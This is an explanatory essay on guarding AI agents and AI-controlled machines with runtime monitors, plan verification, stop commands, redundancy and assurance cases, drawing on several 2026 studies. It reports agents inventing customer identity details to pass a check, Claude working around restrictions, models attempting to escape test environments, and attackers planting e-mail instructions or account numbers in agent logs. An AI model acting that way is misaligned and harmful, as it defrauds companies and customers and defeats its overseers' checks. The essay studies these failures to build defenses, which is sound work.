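The promise holds only if the software has accurate facts and the agent cannot bypass it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a checker for cloud computing that compares each proposed action with the true state of the system, instead of relying on the model's description of it. In the paper's benchmark, policy rules stopped 93% of the unsafe proposals, and a comparison with the model's stated reasons stopped the rest. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. The guarantee assumes every change passes through the checker, so it would not cover an agent that could also log in to the system directly.

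A company can combine fixed checks, which limit the possible loss, with a judge, which catches some of the misuse within those limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts by models to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### One rule, from sentence to enforcement

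Take the rule "no refund before identity is verified". Someone first has to decide whose identity matters and what counts as verification. Suppose the company decides that the identity tool must have returned "match" for the customer who owns the order, during the same conversation. Temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "earlier" to ordinary logic, can then express the rule as

$$\Box\ \forall c\,\big[\text{refund}(c)\rightarrow \mathbf{P}\,\text{verified}(c)\big].$$

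Here $\Box$ means "at every step", $\mathbf{P}$ means "at some earlier step" and $c$ is a customer. The formula allows a refund to a customer only after that customer has passed an identity check.

A monitoring program can track this rule with a small automaton, which is a set of states and the moves between them. Each customer starts as "unverified", and a successful identity check moves them to "verified". A refund to an unverified customer would lead to a third state, "violation", which is permanent. The monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would lead to "violation".

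Suppose order 17 belongs to Ana and order 22 to Ben, and the agent proposes these calls in turn:

| Proposed call | Decision | Ana afterwards | Ben afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 17 | allow | unverified | unverified |
| Refund order 17 | block | unverified | unverified |
| Check Ana's identity (result: no match) | allow | unverified | unverified |
| Check Ana's identity (result: match) | allow | verified | unverified |
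| Refund order 17 | allow | verified | unverified |
| Refund order 22 | block | verified | unverified |

A simpler monitor, with a single "verified" flag for the whole conversation, would have allowed Ben's refund once Ana's identity was verified. The monitor also has to look up the owner of order 22 in the company's database, because the agent might wrongly state that the order is Ana's.

Even this automaton can't detect whether the identity check was genuine. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent made up the name John Doe and the zip code 12345, and the tool accepted them. Language models often guess at facts instead of declining to answer, and here a guess gave the agent access to an account. A monitor would have recorded a successful check. To prevent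 this, the company needs a second rule requiring the name and zip code to come from the customer's own messages.

### When the formula means something else

Suppose a language model translates the refund rule as

$$\Box\ \forall c\,\big[\text{refund}(c)\rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{verified}(c)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later step". This is a perfectly valid formula, but it lets the agent pay first and check afterwards. A verifier could then prove that a plan obeys the formula even though the plan breaks the company's rule.

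Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the main bottleneck. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its translations were valid in form but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%.

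These numbers are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4o is an old model, and the benchmark tests planning problems, which differ from company policies. The reviewers also gave the finding their lowest rating for certainty. But a formula can be valid in form and still have the wrong meaning, which is a good reason for people to check each one. One easy way is to run the formula on short lists of calls that someone has already labelled as allowed or forbidden. A list with the refund before the identity check would expose the mistake above.

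### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor that checks one call at a time may step in too late. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then be blocked from issuing the refund, leaving the customer with neither the flight nor the money. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by checking the whole plan before the agent makes any call.

To set up the system, a language model drafts formal rules from the company's written policy. It also drafts a contract for each tool, which states the conditions that the tool's inputs must meet and that its result will meet. People then correct the drafts. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of test tasks and produced between 24 and 41 rules per set.

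When a request arrives, the model writes a plan as a flowchart, with at most one tool call on each arrow. The plan can branch on earlier results, as in "cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, otherwise refuse". The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every call satisfies its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the rules.

For the last of these proofs, the software adds an imaginary log to the plan and works out what the log would contain at the end of each path. If one path cancels a reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown, its log contains a cancellation but no check, so the proof fails. The model then receives the rule that the plan breaks and tries again, up to eight times.

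The model may still depart from the plan while carrying it out, so a monitor also checks each call. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can look at the rest of the plan for a permitted way to continue. Soteria also has a stricter mode that allows only the calls in the plan.

Checking the plan also helps with rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls, such as "after writing a file, read it back". An agent breaks this rule by leaving out the second call, so there is no call to block. Soteria can reject a plan that doesn't include the read.

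He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks. The table shows how often the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed a task without breaking a rule.

| Guard-rail | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails (a judge model) | 54.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec (a rule monitor) | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
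| Agent Behavioral Contracts (a contract monitor) | 50.0% | 29.8% | 4.7% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

The gains on the customer-service tasks are very large. On the file and document tasks, Opus without a guard-rail completed 30.2% but broke a rule in more than half of those, so although Soteria completed fewer tasks, it completed more without breaking a rule.

Soteria broke no rule in any of the tests. However, its monitor blocks every call that would break one of the formal rules, and the researchers counted violations of those same rules. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The perfect record shows that the monitor works, but it can't show whether any rules are missing.

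The monitor also prevented more rule violations than the proofs did. With GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, 26% of runs broke a rule when the model followed an unverified plan, and 20% still did when Soteria verified the plans but didn't monitor the calls. Plans passed the verifier more often when the planner could reuse verified pieces for standard procedures such as cancellation (65 of 68 plans, compared with 38 of 60 without these pieces).

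Planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from 32 to 80 cents, because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Tasks with files and documents need only one plan, and their cost fell from 97 to 43 cents.

The proofs assume that the plan has no loops and that the tools meet their contracts, but real tools will sometimes break them. If a result breaks the contract, Soteria stops, but only after the tool has acted. A lost reply could be worse, because Soteria reports the error to the model and lets it try again. If the payment service had already issued the refund, the customer could receive it twice. Giving each refund a unique number would let the payment service detect and ignore the repeat.

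Another gap in the plan check is that it traces each value back to the kind of tool that produced it, not to the specific call. A plan could look up two reservations, refund one using the price of the other, and still satisfy the rule that a refund must derive from the reservation.

### Can a blocked agent still finish?

Sah and colleagues tested this with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail tasks. In some runs, a second copy of the same model acted as a verifier and approved or rejected each tool call. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of non-compliant calls. Yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, set-up and type of task, and 5.3% in the other.

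The study's results don't support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, although Dantas and colleagues cite it for that claim and explain the reduction by saying that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. Safe success without a verifier was between zero and 2.6%, so it could fall by almost nothing. With a verifier, GLM-4-9B's safe success on airline tasks rose from 0.7% to about 5%. The clearer drawback was extra computation, since agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

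Most of the violations involved invented identifiers, like John Doe's details, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. The 94.1% figure probably leaves out many of them, because a verifier that only reads text can't easily trace where an identifier came from. After the verifier had rejected three versions of a call in a row, the system ran the last one anyway, so the verifier was not a hard boundary. This happened in only 28 runs, but it is a strange default for a safety mechanism.

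Newer tests with stronger models are more encouraging. Opus 4.6 completed about half of the airline and retail tasks safely with no guard-rail, although He and colleagues used different rules, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But blocking could still do damage, as Opus completed fewer retail tasks safely with each of the three rival guard-rails than with none. The developers of a competing system ran these tests, with only one attempt at each task, so the exact differences deserve some caution.

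Helping the agent find a permitted action seems to matter more than blocking a forbidden one. Soteria does this with its plan. Agent-C restricts the model as it writes, so that the model produces a compliant call instead of a forbidden one. According to Dantas and colleagues, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### What the logs leave out

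A rule about earlier events is only as reliable as the record of them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through a monitor to see which it would flag. The rules required approval before risky actions, including deletions and payments. Many of the runs included attacks, such as instructions hidden in an e-mail for the agent to read.

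The monitor correctly raised no alarm on one recorded run of a search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion, because the confirmation came before the deletion. But the logs in AgentDojo, a large collection, contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. On banking tasks, where honest customers also make payments, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

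The logs also had no timestamps, so the monitor couldn't have enforced a rule such as "approved within the last 24 hours". A better formula would not fix either problem, because the company can't enforce a rule about approvals until it records who approved which action, and when.

Attackers may be able to write part of the record. For example, a rule might allow payments only to accounts that appeared earlier in the run. An attacker can plant a line containing their own account number, and a payment to that account will then look legitimate. In the tests, one planted line defeated a simple check of this kind on 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it, which caused no extra false alarms.

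### After a block

A verifier sometimes blocks an action only because the agent has missed a step, so a good error message names that step. In one run that Sah and colleagues describe, the verifier rejected a flight change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity. The agent apologised, asked for the details and completed the task safely.

Other blocks should be final. If the customer can't prove their identity, no permitted sequence of calls leads to a refund. Microsoft takes this view in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. Under the draft, a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the company had not yet trained its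 models on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Models don't yet reliably stop when they meet a restriction. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that in most cases where Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Failing the task is the right default for refunds, because a customer can usually wait for a late refund, but the company may never recover a fraudulent one. The software around the model should enforce that default. For example, it could end the task after three blocked attempts and send a clerk the request and a list of the calls that have already run. The clerk needs that list because a task that fails halfway can leave problems to fix, as with the cancelled flight.

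### Undo, confirmation and stop commands

Designers can make some actions easier to reverse. A file system can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a mail server can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Other actions allow only a partial remedy. A company can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may have spent it.

Staging means preparing an action before executing it. Soteria first stages a call, such as a refund, with the actual amount and recipient filled in, and runs it only after a check. If much time passes between the check and the call, the software should check again, because a clerk might have paid the same refund in the meantime.

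SABER asks the user to confirm each state-changing call, which interrupts about one turn in six. It also repeats the rules before such calls and removes outdated material from the model's record of the conversation. Together, these measures raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3-Thinking by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. Another language model played the user, so the tests don't show how carefully people would read the confirmation requests.

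After the user responds, SABER runs the next action without asking again. This prevents endless questions, but a revised call could run without anyone's approval. It would be safer to tie each confirmation to one exact call and to copy the amount and recipient into the request directly from that call, whereas SABER's requests contain a model's summary. Confirmation also has to come from the right person, since a fraudster would confirm a fraudulent refund.

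Microsoft's draft requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. One of its tests checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). This requirement is sensible because undoing a task means taking more actions. Suppose an agent has moved 600 of 1,000 files when someone notices that the original disk is failing and tells it to stop. Moving those files back could lose them all.

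A stop command also has to work when the model keeps making tool calls after receiving it. The software that runs the calls can refuse new ones, discard those it has staged and revoke the agent's access to other systems. It can't recall a payment that has left the bank, so whoever issued the command needs a list of the calls that finished and those whose outcome is still unknown.

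## Combining safeguards into a case for the whole system

Safeguards for agents, such as spending limits, monitors and stop commands, and those for machines, such as filters, shields and backup controllers, each provide one kind of protection. But the people a system could hurt need to know whether the whole system is safe. A proof about one part helps show this only if several other things are also true, and the proof can't establish them.

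### Five ways to break a correct proof

Imagine a water-treatment works that stores bleach in one tank and acid in another. A learned policy decides when to unload each delivery, which tank to fill and how fast to run the pumps. Each tank is 5 m high. A simple guard, separate from the policy, reads the level once a second and starts closing the inlet valve when the reading reaches 4.7 m.

Let $h_0$ be the level at which the guard acts, $r$ the fastest rate at which the level can rise, $t_c$ the time between checks and $t_v$ the time the valve takes to close. The level can then never exceed

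$$h_{\max}=h_0+r\,(t_c+t_v).$$

The pumps raise the level by at most 1 cm per second and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, so whatever the policy proposes, the level can't exceed 4.7 + 0.01 × 21 = 4.91 m and the tank can't overflow.

Now suppose the policy sends a load of acid to the bleach tank. The mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas, although the level never passes 3 m. The proof is still correct, but the engineers proved the wrong property, because nobody had written down that acid must never enter the bleach tank. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this link is the weakest in aviation. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. They blame the requirements instead, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

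The model can also be wrong. If the works lets two tankers unload into one tank at once, the level rises by 2 cm per second and could reach 5.12 m. This is the same kind of error as designing a filter for stronger brakes than the car has.

Next, suppose the model is right but crystals on the sensor make its readings 10 cm too low. The guard then acts at a true level of 4.8 m, and the liquid could reach 5.01 m. If the sensor stuck at 4.2 m, the guard would never act.

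The code may not do what the engineers proved, either. Suppose the guard shares a computer with a logging program, which sometimes leaves 15 seconds between checks. The level could then reach 5.05 m. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list "innocuity" among the things engineers have to verify, meaning that any extra software does no unacceptable harm. The logging program fails that test. (A bug in the verifier could break this link too, by making engineers believe a false proof.)

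Finally, a system can fail even when every part works correctly. Suppose another guard protects the pump by opening a bypass to the neighbouring acid tank when pressure builds up behind a closed valve. The bleach tank fills, its guard closes the valve, the pressure rises, and the pump's guard sends bleach into the acid. Both guards behaved as their designers had proved they would. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, and say such interactions caused or worsened disasters including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

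A larger margin helps with some of these problems. If the guard acted at 4.4 m, the tank would not overflow with two tankers, a low reading or late checks, if only one of these happened at a time. With all three at once, the level could reach 5.2 m. No margin would prevent the chlorine danger, because it does not depend on the level.

### Why a second safeguard may add little

The works could add a second safeguard against overflow. If each safeguard misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 1 time in a million. But safeguards often fail together for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, collects definitions of the term from the nuclear, space and industrial-safety fields. Each definition describes several components failing because of something they share.

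A standard way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause and that the rest are independent. If each safeguard misses a fraction $p$ of hazards, the chance that both miss is

$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $\beta=5\%$, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 1 in 20,000. That is 20 times lower than the failure probability of one safeguard alone, but 50 times higher than the estimate that assumed independence.

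Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared 5%, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. Making both safeguards ten times more reliable would reduce the risk only tenfold, to about 1 in 200,000, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the safeguards were independent. Cutting $\beta$ to 1%, without improving either safeguard, would reduce the risk to about 1 in 91,000.

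At the works, both safeguards might read the same level sensor, or separate sensors that a technician calibrated with the same faulty gauge. Two teams might write separate programs from the same drawing, which shows the overflow pipe at 5 m instead of 4.85 m. Learned safeguards may also share training data, so two camera systems that look for leaks could both miss one at night because the data included no night-time leaks. One event can also overload several safeguards at once. The San Francisco blackout, for example, delayed both the help for Waymo's cars and the answers on the company's emergency hotline.

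Later work traced most of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs to a few kinds of mistake, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Code that looks different can still fail on the same inputs, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures differences in code and shared failures separately for programs written by twelve language models.

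Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

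Those percentages can't serve as $\beta$ because they don't measure how often two models are wrong together. They do show a weakness in one common design, in which a second model answers the same question and raises an alarm if the answers differ. When both models are wrong, they often give the same answer, so there is no alarm. Newer models may behave differently, but the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect that better models will be more independent.

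Testing can't easily show that $\beta$ is small, though Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can look for signs of dependence. Removing shared causes is usually more productive than arguing about the exact percentage. For example, the works could make its second safeguard a mechanical float that closes a separate valve without relying on software, electricity or the first sensor.

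### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to systems that contain AI. In the "dependability" approach, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler parts that they can fully understand. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they seek evidence that the AI itself behaves well, through careful training, testing, internal guardrails and examination. Most real systems fall between the two.

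They favour the dependability end because they think strong assurance requires detailed knowledge of how a component works, which isn't currently available for learned components. The float at the works is a good example of what they want, since it requires no knowledge of the policy. Their own example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can detect when the drone is about to leave, and conventional controls can turn it back.

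A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard also has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" and later to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned path against that software's list of objects could have worked correctly and still approved a path that hit her.

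For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying the design of nuclear power stations, which have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift, and a simple shutdown system assured to a very high standard. In a car, a second AI with its own perception could serve as the limitation system, and a conventional emergency brake as the shutdown system. The second AI would not have to be extremely reliable, because its purpose is to make harsh braking rare. If the main system got into danger once in 1,000 hours and the second AI resolved 90% of those cases, the emergency brake would act once in 10,000 hours.

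This is a sensible design, but the emergency brake can't deal with every hazard. For example, it won't help a car that is about to be hit from the side. The case for guarding the AI is very strong when a simple instrument can measure the danger. Otherwise, developers have to rely partly on evidence about the AI, and they should state how much of the safety claim depends on that evidence.

### The assurance case

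An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "the works will not seriously injure anyone through a chemical release more than once in a million years of operation". It breaks this into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one. An assurance case for the works might include these claims:

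| Claim | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the serious hazards | analysis with chemists and operators, records of past accidents | a near miss of a kind not on the list |
| The level never rises faster than 1 cm per second | pump tests, a lock that admits one tanker at a time | a faster rise in the records |
| The level sensor is accurate to 5 cm | calibration, comparison with another type of sensor | the two sensors disagree |
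| The guard checks the level every second | timing analysis, a separate computer | a late check in the log |
| The guards don't defeat one another | joint tests, an inspection showing no pipe between the tanks | unexpected flow in a pipe |

The last column matters because an assurance case can become false after someone approves it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking the smaller claims while the system runs, using what they call safety performance indicators. If the two sensors start to disagree, the works can repair them before the tank overflows. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sets extensive requirements for these indicators.

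An assurance case can also combine kinds of evidence that would be too weak separately. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is only about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have also examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same $n$ hours can support a prediction of about $10n$ more without a failure.

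A company that wanted confidence in 100,000 hours of operation, roughly a year for eleven machines, would therefore need 10,000 hours of testing, or six weeks on ten machines. A first year without failures would then support a longer prediction for the second. This is a practical way to avoid the very long tests that rare failures require, but it depends on the 95%. Engineers might be able to justify that figure for a guard with a few hundred lines of code, but not for a learned policy that nobody understands in detail.

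The argument in an assurance case can be unsound, and the people who write it usually want the system approved, so others should try to refute it. At the works, a chemist who asks what happens if a driver connects to the wrong tank could be more useful than another proof about the level.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach to extending mathematical guarantees to very capable AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the model to check that the outputs meet the specification. The AI's output takes effect only after this check. At the works, the formula for the level is a very small world model, and "the level never exceeds 5 m" is the specification.

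The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the proposal does not solve this problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. It also criticises a related proposal to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that each sequence is safe for humans, because such a proof would require biological knowledge that nobody has.

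Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. The formula for the tank works this way because it assumes that the pumps always run at full speed. Ammann also proposes proving safety only for short periods, and using a monitor to watch for events that contradict the model so that a backup can take over. At the works, the monitor could detect, long before the level reached 4.7 m, that two tankers were filling the tank at 2 cm per second.

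In the comments on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. His complaint that the proposal was "vaporware" without a demonstration was fairer. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, answers that powerful AI will probably find and exploit any weakness that a proof hasn't ruled out. If he is right, proofs would be valuable, but that doesn't show that anyone can produce them.

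Omohundro's answer about DNA is stronger. He would have a safety board approve a list of sequences and let the machine make only those. Software can reliably check a sequence against the list, and people still make the hard biological judgements, but the machine can't make anything new until the board has assessed it.

Ammann accepts that the approach suits some fields much better than others. Electricity grids and supply chains, which are understood scientifically, are better candidates than chatbots, since nobody knows how to specify safety for open-ended conversation. Bloomfield and Rushby make a broader criticism. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find only three in the proposal. The missing steps include looking for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them and writing the assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and the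 most likely to go wrong.

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research funder ARIA. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme had cancelled its plan to train specialised AI, because ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme also dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications and chose eight cybersecurity projects instead. Existing physical projects will continue to their planned end.

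In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that international agreement to put powerful AI behind such checks has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let many AI agents write proofs. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software, even on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks, but producing the proofs took a lot of work.

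ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling physical systems. But the programme has moved towards software, where the model can be most accurate, and the physical demonstration that critics wanted is now a lower priority. Proofs that take less work to produce would still help the works, for example by showing that an attacker can't change the guard's threshold over the internet. They would not reveal that nobody had considered the danger of mixing acid with bleach. ARIA recognises this problem in the May 2026 plan, where it expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check.

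### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't prescribe a particular fallback, set a failure rate or require independent safeguards.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in water supply. It defines these to include parts whose failure endangers people, so the policy at the works could well count. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own European safety laws instead. The 2024 text made Article 15 apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Operators can find the date that applies to them in the amended Act.

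ASTM F3269 is a voluntary aircraft standard that describes designs like Simplex. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition widened the scope to aircraft in general. Manufacturers have to follow it only if a regulator or a contract requires it. The standard closely fits the dependability approach, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition as support for guarding AI with conventional parts.

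ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers both AI used inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works normally but fails to recognise a pedestrian. A carmaker needs both kinds of analysis because a learned component can cause a crash without any fault that a mechanic or programmer could find.
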